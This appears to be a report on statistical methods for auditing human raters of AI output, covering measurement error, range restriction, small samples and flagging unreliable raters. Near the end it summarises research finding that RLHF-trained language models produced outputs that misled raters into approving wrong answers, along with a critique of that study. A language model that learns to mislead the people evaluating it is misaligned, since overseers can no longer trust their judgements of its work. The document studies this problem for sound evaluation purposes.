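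The test can barely detect bias when each item has only one score. Olivera Aguilar simulated data in which the score was biased against one group by up to 1.2 standard deviations. Even with samples of 20,000, the test rejected the false model about 5% of the time, no more often than it would reject a true one. In the fitted model, the bias appeared as a larger difference in average quality between the groups. This fit often required a negative error variance, which is impossible, and Olivera Aguilar suggests using that as a warning sign in samples of 500 or more. Tests with two scores per item had more power. A joint audit therefore needs more than one label per output, as does a test of invariance alone.

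Culpepper and colleagues ran a joint test on data from 176 US colleges, using three sections of the SAT to estimate a common ability. Ordinary regression found a significant intercept gap between Black and white students in 153 of 247 cohorts. In 41 of those, the gap was no longer significant once the model allowed for error in the scores. But the average gap fell only from 0.19 to 0.17 grade points, so random error explained little of it. Some gaps may have lost significance because the method is less precise.

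In the measurement part of the model, Black students scored 0.35 standard deviations lower in mathematics than white students with the same estimated ability, but writing showed almost no such difference. These results assume that the reading section measures both groups equally well, and Culpepper and colleagues note that a larger achievement gap in mathematics than in reading could produce the same pattern. A joint audit of raters would need a similar anchor, such as a question that every rater is known to apply in the same way to code and to medical advice.

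## How error and limited data distort the comparison

Random error in labels separates the regression lines of two content types whenever their average quality differs. Error, filtering and small samples also make real slope differences hard to detect with the standard regression test, and they produce intercept differences even when the rater treats both types of content alike. Analysts usually compare intercepts only after finding no difference in slopes, so if the slope test misses a rater whose labels are less informative, they move on to the intercepts and may wrongly attribute the problem to severity.

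### A false difference that grows with the data

Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, calculated how often a hiring test would falsely show an intercept difference. In their example, true test scores correlate at 0.50 with job performance, and a fifth of the people belong to a minority group whose average score is one standard deviation lower. A perfectly reliable test would falsely show a significant difference in the usual 5% of samples. A test with a reliability of 0.80 would do so in 11.7% of samples of 250 people and 45.8% of samples of 1,500.

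The same arithmetic applies to a rater who scores code and medical advice, if a fifth of the answers are medical and these are one standard deviation worse on average. Reliability within each content type is then 0.77, slightly below the 0.80 for all the answers together. By the earlier formula, the gap between the lines is 0.5 × 0.23 × 1 = 0.115 standard deviations of the outcome, however many labels the developer collects. Only the standard error changes:

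| Labels | Gap between the lines | Standard error | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.115 | 0.151 | 11.7% |
| 1,500 | 0.115 | 0.062 | 45.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.115 | 0.024 | 99.8% |

Chance alone would produce a difference 5% of the time. Aguinis and colleagues write that researchers with 1,500 cases would find one nearly 46% of the time "due to chance alone", but the excess comes from a systematic gap, which is easier to detect with more data. The test is right that the lines for observed scores differ, but this difference doesn't mean that the rater is more generous to medical advice.

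Raters who receive random samples from the same pool of answers judge answers of equal quality on average, so this problem mainly affects comparisons between content types.

### Three million simulated conditions

Aguinis and colleagues then ran a simulation that varied these factors:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| True slope and intercept differences (share of the variance in performance that each explains) | 0 to 15% |
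| Sample size | 100 to 1,000 |
| Minority share of the sample | 10% to 50% |
| Gap between the groups' average test scores | 0 to 1 standard deviation |
| Reliability of the test, and of the performance measure | 0.70 to 1.00 each |
| Share of scores kept after selection | Top 10% to all |

Combining every value with every other gave 3,185,000 conditions. With 5,000 samples for each, the simulation covered almost 16 billion samples.

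When the slopes truly differed, the slope test detected the difference 56% of the time on average. In conditions typical of cognitive ability tests, it detected a slope difference that explained 1% of the variance only 14% of the time, and one that explained 4% only 39% of the time. When neither slopes nor intercepts differed, the intercept test gave a false positive 9% of the time on average, while the slope test did so about 5% of the time. Across all conditions, the samples overstated the intercept difference by 69%.

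Sample size had one of the strongest effects on the slope test's power (its chance of detecting a real difference), apart from the size of the difference itself. Narrow ranges and small minority groups also affected power more than unreliable measures did, at least when reliability was 0.70 or higher.

Mattern and Patterson (2013) responded with real admissions data in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*. According to Aguinis and Culpepper, the data covered more than 475,000 students, and regression plots showed that the common line consistently overpredicted Black students' grades. The plots confirm the pattern but don't settle its cause, since measurement error could also produce it.

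### A large study with little power

Even a study of 18,000 people can have little chance of detecting a slope difference. In 1999, Rotundo and Sackett compared 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers who had taken a US government aptitude test, and found no slope difference. Scores correlated with supervisors' ratings at 0.15 for white workers and 0.10 for Black workers. Aguinis and colleagues assumed the observed difference was the true one and calculated that the study had a 10.1% chance of detecting it. By their estimate, raising that chance to 80% would take about 90,000 white and 32,000 Black workers, and ratings with a reliability of 0.90.

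The 10.1% depends on how the calculation treats unreliability. Aguinis and colleagues assumed reliabilities of 0.90 for the test and 0.52 for the ratings. But the correlations of 0.15 and 0.10 came from real scores and ratings, so they already reflected the error in both. The calculation gives 10.1% only if it reduces the correlations for unreliability again. Without the second reduction, the chance is about 16%.

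The study's power depends even more on the size of the assumed difference. The observed slopes were 0.158 and 0.123, a difference of 0.035. The study would have detected a true difference of 0.10 about 79% of the time. Calculating power from the observed difference adds little, because a non-significant result always gives a power of about 50% or less.

The 95% confidence interval for the slope difference runs from about −0.04 to 0.11. The data are consistent with equal slopes, but also with a slope for Black workers only a third as steep as the one for white workers.

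### Range restriction

Range restriction occurs when the data cover only part of the range of scores or quality the developer wants to draw conclusions about. Suppose an automatic check removes the 50 clearly bad answers from Rater A's 200 coding answers before A sees them. A approves 80 of the 100 good answers and 9 of the 50 barely bad ones. A's correlation drops from 0.70 to 0.59 and the slope from 0.71 to 0.57, although A judges the remaining answers as before. A developer who compared A with an equally skilled rater who saw unfiltered answers would wrongly conclude that A's labels were less informative.

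The developer may instead deploy only the answers that the rater scored highly, and learn outcomes only for those. If the relation is a straight line, the slope stays the same on average, but the correlation falls and the slope becomes harder to estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve and only the top half is kept, their standard deviation falls to 60% of its earlier value. With half as many answers as well, the standard error of the slope more than doubles.

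The same cut-off can also narrow the spread of scores more in one group than in another. *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings* (Roth, Le and colleagues, 2014) simulated a test that correlated with performance at 0.30 among both Black and white applicants. A fifth of the applicants were Black, and their average score was 0.86 standard deviations below that of white applicants. Hiring the top-scoring half of all applicants lowered the correlation to 0.20 among white employees and 0.15 among Black employees. The spread of scores among those hired was 63% of its original size for white employees and 49% for Black employees, because fewer Black applicants scored far above the cut-off. The same pattern appeared in real scores on the ACT, a US college admissions test, where keeping the top 60% of test takers left 74% of the original spread for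 white students and 64% for Black students.

The usual correction is

corrected correlation = r / √(u² + r²(1 − u²))

where r is the observed correlation and u is the standard deviation of scores after selection divided by the one before. With a separate u for each group, both correlations return to about 0.30. With the combined figure of 0.59 for both groups, they become 0.32 for white employees and 0.25 for Black employees, so the correction itself leaves a false difference. Roth and colleagues ran this comparison after learning that a well-known organization used a single ratio for all groups. A developer who applies one cut-off to code and medical advice should likewise measure the loss of spread separately for each.

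Range restriction can also make a slope difference look like an intercept difference. Suppose the lines for code and medical advice cross at the average score, and the developer has outcomes only for high scores. The lines are apart throughout that range, so a test that assumes they are parallel will probably find a gap. In one set of simulated conditions, Aguinis and colleagues kept the top 40% of scores from samples of 1,000. The intercept test gave a false positive 7% of the time when the slopes were equal, and 82% of the time when a slope difference explained 4% of the variance. The gap is real for the answers the developer can see, but the developer can infer little from it about the rater's general severity.

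Personnel psychologists disagree about when to correct for range restriction, mainly because they often don't know how widely scores varied before selection. Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that studies of current employees usually involve little restriction, so many earlier corrections had been too large. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* notes that their revised estimates of validity often differ greatly from earlier ones. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), a reply to critics, they endorse the correction when the necessary information is available. They are concerned about combining many studies that don't report how employers selected people, and they think leaving out the correction in those cases usually understates validity only modestly.

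*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* objects that many studies of current employees do show range restriction, and that when a report doesn't describe the selection process, this isn't evidence that no restriction occurred. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, identify one source of overcorrection as researchers' use of national norms instead of the spread of scores among recent local applicants.

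A developer can often avoid this dispute by keeping the answers that a filter removes and having raters label a random sample of them. This is safer than using the formula, which assumes a straight-line relation, equal scatter around the line and selection by the score itself. Rater A's example breaks those assumptions because the labels are approve/reject verdicts and the filter acted on quality. If A will see only filtered answers, the uncorrected 0.59 is the right measure of A's usefulness in that job. The developer needs the figure for unfiltered answers only to compare A with raters who see a wider range.

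### Unequal group sizes

The precision of a comparison depends mainly on the size of the smaller group. Suppose a developer has outcomes for 2,000 coding answers and 100 medical answers, all scored by one rater. The true slope of outcome against score is 0.5 for coding and 0.3 for medicine. In both groups, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, as does the scatter of outcomes around the line.

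| Coding answers | Medical answers | Standard error of the slope difference | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.102 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 100 | 0.101 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.074 | 77% |
| 1,050 | 1,050 | 0.044 | Over 99% |

Another 100 medical answers would improve the comparison a lot, while another 2,000 coding answers would barely change it. The original 2,100 answers give about as precise a comparison as 190 of each kind would. Similarly, the 1,212 Black workers in Rotundo and Sackett's study were less than 7% of the sample but account for about 95% of the sampling variance in the slope difference.

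Very small groups can also bias a correlation after correction for range restriction. Roth and colleagues estimated how many minority employees a study needs to keep this bias within 5%. For example, it needs at least 53 if the employer hires half of all applicants and a fifth of applicants belong to the minority. A group of that size makes the estimate roughly right on average, but a single study can still be far off. With 53 people, an observed correlation of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.13, so a study could easily show no correlation or one twice as strong.

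### When the noise is the defect

Researchers who study test bias treat random error in the predictor as a nuisance, because they want to know how a person's ability relates to later performance. In an audit of raters, the predictor is the rater's label, and its random error may come from guessing or lapses of attention, which are among the defects the audit is meant to find.

In the slope equation from Aguinis and Culpepper, less reliable labels give a flatter slope, so raters who differ only in the amount of random error in their labels will have different slopes. Suppose raters L and M score the same answers. True quality has a variance of 1, and each extra point of quality raises the expected outcome by 0.5. L's random error has a variance of 0.25, and M's has a variance of 1.

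| | Rater L | Rater M |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Observed slope | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Slope corrected for unreliability | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When L scores an answer two points above average, the expected outcome is 0.8 above average. When M does, it is 0.5 above average. Dividing each slope by the rater's reliability removes this difference. The corrected slopes describe what would happen if each rater scored every answer so many times that the random errors cancelled out. The developer has only a single score from M, so a decision about how much to trust that score should use the uncorrected slope.

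In the simulation by Aguinis and colleagues, both groups had the same reliability in every condition, so its low rate of false slope differences doesn't apply to raters who differ in how noisy they are.

Correction can still help explain a poor result. If M's slope matches L's after correction, M is noisy but understands quality as well as L does, so averaging repeated labels or giving M more time may help. If M's slope remains lower, M probably also makes stable mistakes, which averaging repeated labels won't remove.

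That diagnosis depends on how the developer measured reliability. In the earlier example, the rater's scores had a variance of 10, with 4 from quality, 4 from a steady preference for comments and 2 from noise. The scores correlate with quality at 0.63. Correcting for the reliability of repeated labels, which is 0.80, raises the correlation to 0.63/√0.80 = 0.71, but the preference for comments still lowers it.

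The developer could instead base the correction on agreement with a second rater, whose scores have the same three parts but reflect an unrelated preference, such as one for short answers. The two raters' scores would correlate at only 0.40, and the corrected correlation would be 0.63/√0.40, or 1.00. This correction removes the effect of the first rater's stable preference as well as the noise, so a rater who values comments as much as quality appears perfect.

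Raters don't cause the random error in the criterion, so an audit of raters should normally correct for that error but not for error in the labels. When all raters are noisier on medical advice, the cause may be vague instructions or hard questions. Their medical labels are still less informative, but replacing the raters may not help.

### Choosing the answers and reporting the uncertainty

A model that allows for error in the labels can remove the false intercept gap, but only if its estimate of reliability is accurate. In the example with a gap of 0.115, the correct reliability within each content type is 0.77. If the developer assumes 0.85, a gap of about 0.05 remains. Assuming 0.70 instead produces a gap of about 0.05 in the opposite direction. The developer therefore needs enough repeated labels for each content type to estimate reliability closely.

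Aguinis and colleagues recommend making tests more reliable, reducing the difference in average scores between groups, and calculating power before collecting data. Employers have limited control over who applies, but a developer can choose which answers to put in an audit. For example, the developer can sort answers by an independent measure of quality, such as a separate expert's grade, and draw equal numbers from each level for both code and medical advice. This makes the average quality of the two groups more similar, covers a wider range of quality, and keeps the groups the same size.

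Matching medical and coding answers on the expert's grades reduces the difference in their true quality, but doesn't remove it if the grades contain random error. If medical answers are worse on average, this error means they will tend to be worse than coding answers with the same grade.

The choice of levels also affects the results. If the audit contained only clearly good and clearly bad code in equal numbers, Rater A's correlation would be 0.93 instead of 0.70. A developer should include borderline answers, and should weight each level by how common it is in ordinary work before using the results to predict outcomes there.

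Confidence intervals are more useful than significance tests, especially if the developer decides in advance how large a difference would matter. If the whole interval lies below that size, the developer can treat the slopes as close enough. If it includes both zero and differences that matter, the developer needs more data. However, an ordinary interval allows only for sampling error. With 10,000 labels in the earlier example, the typical 95% interval for the intercept gap would run from 0.07 to 0.16, even though the rater holds code and medical advice to the same standard.

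## Chance differences among many raters

Limited data can hide a real difference between two groups. It also creates apparent differences when a developer compares a hundred raters at once. Even if every rater were equally good, some would look far better than others by luck after labelling a few dozen checked items (items whose criterion value is known). The closest precedent is research on whether some job interviewers predict performance better than others.

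### Are some interviewers better than others?

Pulakos, Schmitt and colleagues (1996) studied 62 interviewers who each held about 25 structured interviews. They correlated each interviewer's ratings with the later job performance of the people hired. The correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.65, but the team concluded that sampling error could account for all of the variation. Judge, Higgins and Cable (2000), in their review of interview research, *The Employment Interview*, nevertheless saw "vast differences" in these figures and concluded that employers should select their interviewers carefully.

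The arithmetic supports Pulakos's team. If the true correlation is ρ and an interviewer has n cases, the standard error of the observed correlation is about

(1 − ρ²) / √(n − 1)

With a true correlation of 0.3 and 25 cases, the standard error of the correlation is 0.91/√24, or 0.19. The lowest and highest of 62 draws from a bell curve usually lie about 2.3 standard deviations from the average. So 62 equally good interviewers would produce correlations from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, which is about the range that Pulakos's team observed.

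Van Iddekinge, Sager and colleagues (2006), in *The Variability of Criterion-Related Validity Estimates Among Interviewers and Interview Panels*, found a more mixed result. Panels drawn from 64 senior non-commissioned officers in the US Army interviewed 944 junior ones. The correlations between interviewers' ratings and several measures of performance varied considerably from one interviewer to another. The amount of variation depended on what the interview assessed and which performance measure the ratings had to predict. Statistical artefacts appeared to explain most or all of the variation for some of these combinations, but there may have been real differences among interviewers for the others.

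If interviewers use the rating scale differently, pooling their ratings should weaken the overall correlation with performance. Dreher, Ash and Hancock argued in 1988 that it does, but Pulakos's team found no such loss. Judge and colleagues note that the earlier work concerned unstructured interviews, where interviewers have more freedom to differ. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* gives some support to the 1988 argument. Assessments predicted performance better when the same assessor saw every candidate than when different assessors saw different candidates, although few studies allowed this comparison and there were signs of publication bias. Like interviewers in structured interviews, raters who follow a detailed policy may differ less than raters who simply choose the answer they prefer.

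### Subtracting what chance would produce

The range depends on only two people, so it is a poor measure of how much a pool varies. A better method uses the variance of all the correlations:

true variance = observed variance − expected sampling variance

Suppose 62 raters have 25 checked items each, and their correlations average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The observed variance is 0.040, and the expected sampling variance is 0.91²/24, or 0.0345. Subtracting leaves 0.0055, so the estimated standard deviation of the raters' true correlations is about 0.07, much less than the observed 0.20.

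metafor's *Hunter and Schmidt Method*, a guide to a statistics package, applies the same subtraction to 160 correlations from studies of employment interviews. About three-quarters of the variation remains, and the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.13 around an average of 0.20. So the method doesn't always explain the variation away. These correlations came from different studies, though, and not from colleagues who interviewed for the same job.

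The formula for sampling variance requires the true correlation, which is unknown. Using each rater's own correlation instead makes high scores that are due to luck look too precise. With 25 items, the estimated standard error is 0.12 for a rater who scores 0.65 and 0.19 for one who scores 0.30. Hunter and Schmidt therefore use the average correlation for everyone. Aguinis (2001), in *Estimation of Sampling Variance of Correlations in Meta-Analysis*, compared the two approaches by simulation. With a true correlation of 0.3 and samples of 60, using individual correlations understated the sampling variance by 4.9%, and using the average understated it by 2.4%. When sampling variance is understated, too much of the observed variance remains after subtracting it, and a developer may mistake chance differences between raters for real ones.

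Raters may truly differ even when their correlations vary only as much as chance predicts, because the observed variance is itself uncertain. If 62 raters with 25 items each showed exactly that much variation, their true correlations could still have a standard deviation of up to about 0.13 (the upper end of a 95% interval). With an average correlation of 0.3, a sixth of the raters would then be below 0.17 and another sixth above 0.43. The interviewer study's data are therefore consistent with no true differences, but also with fairly large ones.

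Having more raters makes it easier to tell whether accuracy varies across a pool, even if each rater labels few items. Suppose 100 raters have an average accuracy of 80%, and each labels 50 checked items. If all were equally accurate, their scores would have a variance of 0.80 × 0.20/50, which is 32 in squared percentage points. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 4 points, the variance would be 32 + 16 = 48. Chance typically moves the variance of 100 such scores by only about 4.5, so a developer would usually see that the raters differ. Identifying the weak raters takes much more data.

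### One significant correlation and one that isn't

Equally good raters can be classified differently under the common shortcut of testing each rater separately and treating those with a significant correlation as valid and the rest as unreliable. Suppose two raters each score 60 answers, and one rater's scores correlate with the criterion at 0.35 (p = 0.006) and the other's at 0.15 (p = 0.25). Only the first correlation is significant, but a direct test of the difference between the two gives p = 0.25, so the data are consistent with the raters being equally good.

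The statistician Andrew Gelman described this fallacy in a blog post, *the difference* (2005). In his example, one experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is statistically significant. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so it could easily be due to chance. Gelman and Stern later made the same point in a paper, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006).

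The problem also affects results with p-values far from 0.05. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which nearly everyone would ignore, with one of 0.005, which many would call very strong evidence. The corresponding estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, they would differ by 1.53/√2, or about 1.1 standard errors of the difference.

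### How many checked items each rater needs

To tell two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ apart, each needs about this many checked items:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For accuracies of 80% and 70%, the formula gives 2.80² × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 290 items per rater.

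The sample size above is for one planned comparison. If a developer tests 100 equally good raters at the 5% level, five will fail by chance on average, and the probability that at least one fails is over 99% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 100 tests uses a level of 0.05%. This raises the critical value z₁ to 3.48 and the required sample size to about 690 items.

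| Comparison | Items per rater, one test | Items per rater, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| One rater at 80%, another at 70% | 290 | 690 |
| One rater at 80%, another at 75% | 1,090 | 2,600 |
| A rater at 70% against a fixed standard of 80% | 140 | 320 |

Comparing every rater with every other would be worse, because 100 raters form 4,950 pairs. Testing each rater against a fixed standard, such as the accuracy the project needs, takes only 100 tests, and in each test only the rater's own score is uncertain.

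Giving raters the same items also reduces the number needed, because raters tend to mislabel the same hard ones. Suppose that out of every 100 items, one rater mislabels 20 and another mislabels 30, with 15 mislabeled by both. A test that compares their labels item by item would need about 155 shared items for a single comparison, instead of 290 separate items for each rater.

### Shrinking each estimate towards the average

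A developer usually has to act before every rater has hundreds of checked items. Shrinkage gives a better estimate from the data available by combining a rater's own record with the average of the pool:

estimate = pool average + w × (rater's score − pool average)

w = true variance / (true variance + sampling variance)

The weight w is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Take the pool with an average of 80% and a true standard deviation of 4 points, and a rater who scored 68%:

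| | After 50 items | After 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| True variance | 16 | 16 |
| Sampling variance | 32 | 3.2 |
| Weight on the rater's own score | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Estimated accuracy | 76% | 70% |
| 95% range | 70% to 82% | 67% to 73% |
| Chance that true accuracy is below 75% | 38% | Over 99% |

A rater who scores 68% after 50 items is more likely to be slightly weak and unlucky than very weak, because the pool contains many more slightly weak raters. After 500 items, bad luck can explain much less of the shortfall.

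Shrinkage can reverse the ranking of two raters. A rater who scored 60% on 20 items has a shrunken estimate of 77%, while one who scored 72% on 500 items has a shrunken estimate of 73%. A table of raw scores would put the first rater at the bottom, even though the evidence against the second is much stronger.

The formula also assumes that true accuracies roughly follow a bell curve. This assumption fails if most raters are about equally accurate and a few are guessing. Suppose 95% of raters are right 80% of the time, and the other 5% guess between two labels and are right half the time. A rater who scored 56% on 50 items would get a shrunken estimate of 66%, an accuracy that nobody in this pool has. Given the actual mix, the chance that this rater is guessing is about 98%. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, recommend estimating the shape of the distribution from the data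 instead of assuming it. The shape matters most for raters with extreme scores, who are the ones a developer cares about.

They also question ranking by the shrunken estimate when the aim is to find the worst or best members of a group. An alternative is to rank by the probability that each member is beyond a cut-off. In the bell-curve pool, about a tenth of raters have a true accuracy below 75%. The rater who scored 68% on 50 items has an estimate of 76.0% and a 38% chance of being below that cut-off. A rater who scored 75% on 500 items has a slightly lower estimate, 75.8%, but only about a 30% chance, because the larger sample makes a true accuracy far below the estimate less likely.

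No formula makes up for too little data. Gu and Koenker calculated how well a rule could pick out the top tenth of a group when the distributions of true quality and noise were fully known. When both followed bell curves of about equal spread, only about half of those selected truly belonged there. By symmetry, the same holds for the bottom tenth. In the example pool, noise equals the true spread when each rater has 100 checked items, so a developer who then dismissed the worst-looking ten of 100 raters would be wrong about roughly half of them.

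### Why the worst-looking rater improves

If 100 raters with a true accuracy of 80% each labelled 50 items, the lowest score would typically be about 65%. In the pool with real differences, the lowest score would typically be about 63%, and that rater's true accuracy would be about 74% on average. The rater would therefore tend to score 11 points higher on a second test of 50 items, without having become more accurate. This regression to the mean happens because a rater usually comes last through both low skill and bad luck, and the bad luck tends not to repeat. The highest scorer's result tends to fall on a second test for the same reason.

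A developer who retrained the worst rater between the two tests would probably credit the training with those 11 points. The developer could find out how much of the gain came from the training by retraining a random selection of the low scorers and retesting them all.

Regression to the mean is also why flagging a rater as possibly unreliable requires fresh data. The developer picked the rater because the first score was low, so that score probably understates the rater's accuracy. A score from a new batch doesn't have this bias. In principle, a shrunken estimate already corrects for the selection, but only if the developer has the right average and spread for the pool. A check on fresh items doesn't depend on those assumptions, but the items need to come from the rater's ordinary mix of work.

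Testing in two stages also saves labels. If the developer gives everyone 50 checked items and retests only the ten lowest scorers, the correction has to cover ten tests instead of 100. Each retest against the 80% standard needs about 230 new items. The total is about 7,300 labels, compared with about 32,000 if all 100 raters label the 320 items in the table above. However, a weak rater who scores well by luck in the first stage won't be retested.

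### Limiting the share of false flags

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false flag, which may be stricter than a developer needs if a flag only leads to a retest. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are wrong. Suppose 90 raters are right 80% of the time and ten are right 70% of the time, and the developer flags anyone who scores 68% or less on 50 items. On average, this flags 2.8 of the better raters and 4.3 of the weaker ones. About four in ten flags are false, even though only 3% of the better raters are flagged.

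The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard way to limit this share. To keep it to 10% among 100 raters, the developer sorts their p-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with 0.001, the second with 0.002 and so on. The developer then flags the rater with the last p-value below its limit, along with everyone earlier in the list. If the lowest five p-values are 0.0003, 0.0011, 0.0024, 0.0035 and 0.0049, and all the others exceed their limits, the procedure flags five raters. Bonferroni, with a single limit of 0.0005, would flag one.

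*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) applies this kind of control to raters who compare pairs. It looks for position bias, the habit of choosing the left or right option regardless of content. The method pairs each rater's bias term with an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that has no real effect. If a threshold flags many knockoffs, it is probably flagging many unbiased raters too, so the method raises the threshold until the estimated share of false flags is acceptable.

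In simulations with 100 unbiased raters and 50 biased ones, a 10% target gave an actual false share of between 10% and 13%, and the method found at least 48 of the biased raters on average. With the same target on real data, it flagged these numbers of raters:

| Task | Raters | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two people looks older | 94 | 17 |
| Which of two texts is harder to read | 346 | 6 |
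| Which of two universities is more attractive | 340 | 36 |

Nobody knows which raters in these datasets were actually biased, but the age task had a known correct order, and correcting for the flagged raters' bias brought the estimated ranking of some closely matched images closer to it. The method also uses more than how often a rater chose each side. In the reading task, two raters each chose the left text six times out of six. The method flagged the one whose choices matched the overall ranking three times, but not the one whose choices matched it five times.

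Controlling the false discovery rate limits errors across the whole list of flagged raters, but provides little information about any one of them. In the university task, the 36 flagged raters include one who had made a single comparison and another who had made two. A developer might accept a list on which a tenth of the flags are wrong, but should still collect more labels from those two raters before acting.

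### What larger datasets find

Studies with more cases per rater have found real differences between raters, though the interviewer studies might suggest that such differences are mostly noise. One was the study of radiologists, who read an average of more than 1,400 X-rays each. Another was *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, in which Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The 1996 study had the same number of interviewers, but the judges had about 610 cases each (37,855 in total) instead of 25. For each judge, the researchers compared the rate at which released defendants missed court or were rearrested with the rate expected if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. After allowing for sampling error, they estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did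 better.

They also tested whether the differences lasted. For the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half of their records, they used shrunken estimates from the first half to predict results in the second. The correlation was 0.64 after allowing for noise. For each percentage point by which a judge's predicted rate exceeded the algorithm's, the judge's later rate exceeded the algorithm's by 0.69 points on average. The expected figure is 1 if skill is perfectly stable and the shrinkage is exactly right, and 0 if the early differences were pure luck. The standard error was 0.27, so the result is consistent with 1 and clearly above 0. A developer can run the same test by splitting each rater's checked items into an earlier and a later half.

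Even with this much data, Angelova and colleagues thought the estimates for single judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably how each one performed. If a judge released 500 defendants and about 16% of them missed court or were rearrested, that rate would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from chance alone. On average, the judges did 2.4 points worse than the algorithm.

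## Where human labels of AI output have been found to lose signal

Studies of people who rate AI output rarely have as much data as studies of radiologists and bail judges. Most either compare pooled labels with a verified outcome or compare raters with one another without any outcome. A few have still found content for which labels predict the truth much less well.

### False approvals before and after training

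*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured raters' errors on the output of two small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or an imitation of it.

| | Questions about a long text | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or students | 10 students with experience in Python |
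| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes, with the option of running tests |
| Pay per label | $3 if right, $1.50 if wrong | $1 to $9, depending on accuracy and stated confidence |
| Criterion | The answer chosen by three to five readers without a time limit | Passing every unit test (34 on average) |

The pay scheme treated wrong approvals and wrong rejections alike, so it gave raters no reason to approve more, but it did distort the confidence they stated. A programmer who was 60% sure would earn $5.80 on average by claiming certainty and $3.20 by claiming to be 75% sure.

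Raters made more errors after training in all three experiments. The false approval rate below is the share of incorrect outputs that raters approved.

| Source of the training reward | Errors before | Errors after | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions: model of human judgements on this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Text questions: model of general human preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
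| Programs: passing two simple tests, to imitate raters' own checks | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen's team calculated the rise in false approvals on questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so neither a change in the base rate nor differences between questions can explain it. They also assigned questions to raters at random and didn't tell the raters which version had produced an output.

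The programming results suggest that raters lost skill rather than simply becoming more lenient, since leniency alone would have increased both correct and wrong approvals. Approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and errors by 14.4, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Assuming that share stayed exactly the same, raters wrongly approved about 14 more programs in every 100 and correctly approved about as many as before.

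The size of the effect is uncertain because the programming sample included about 100 problems that both versions got wrong. If each program received one label, the 95% interval for the 18-point rise in false approvals would run from about 5 to 32 points.

Errors increased for nine of the ten programmers, but this doesn't show whether some lost more skill than others. If each labelled about 25 programs from each version and all had the same true increase in error rate, eight or nine would typically show an increase. Wen's team had also screened out ten of the original 20 programmers and ten of the 45 readers during a trial, so the remaining raters probably varied less than raters in an ordinary pool.

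The programmers' labels correlated at 0.49 with the test results and at 0.63 with each other. If their errors had been independent, their labels would have correlated at only 0.49², or 0.24, with each other. So the programmers seem to have made many of the same mistakes. Part of the overlap may come from the test criterion, which treats a program that fails one test the same as one that fails them all, even though raters may agree on which of the two is better.

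### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that flaws in the training produced much of this result. In the text task, the model being trained was given only the beginning of each story. They used GPT-4o to check these shortened training stories, and it classified 88.6% as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't reward answers for being correct.

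Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose but accuracy did not. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it ended near 50%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

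Chandna and colleagues reran only the experiment with the general preference model, and without human raters. In the programming task, the training software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. They think these limits may have contributed to the effect, but would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of it.

Wen and colleagues reply that popular training software often shortens inputs. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long text. Their reply appears in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique.

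The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes output harder to judge, at least for the text task, but it doesn't change the measured error rates. Whatever the cause, raters with the same time and pay gave less informative labels on one version's output than on the other's, so a developer who measures raters' accuracy on one model can't assume it will hold for the next.

### Accepting wrong answers

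A more recent experiment with code found a similar weakness without any training in between. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which state what should be true at a given point in a program. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident in both cases.

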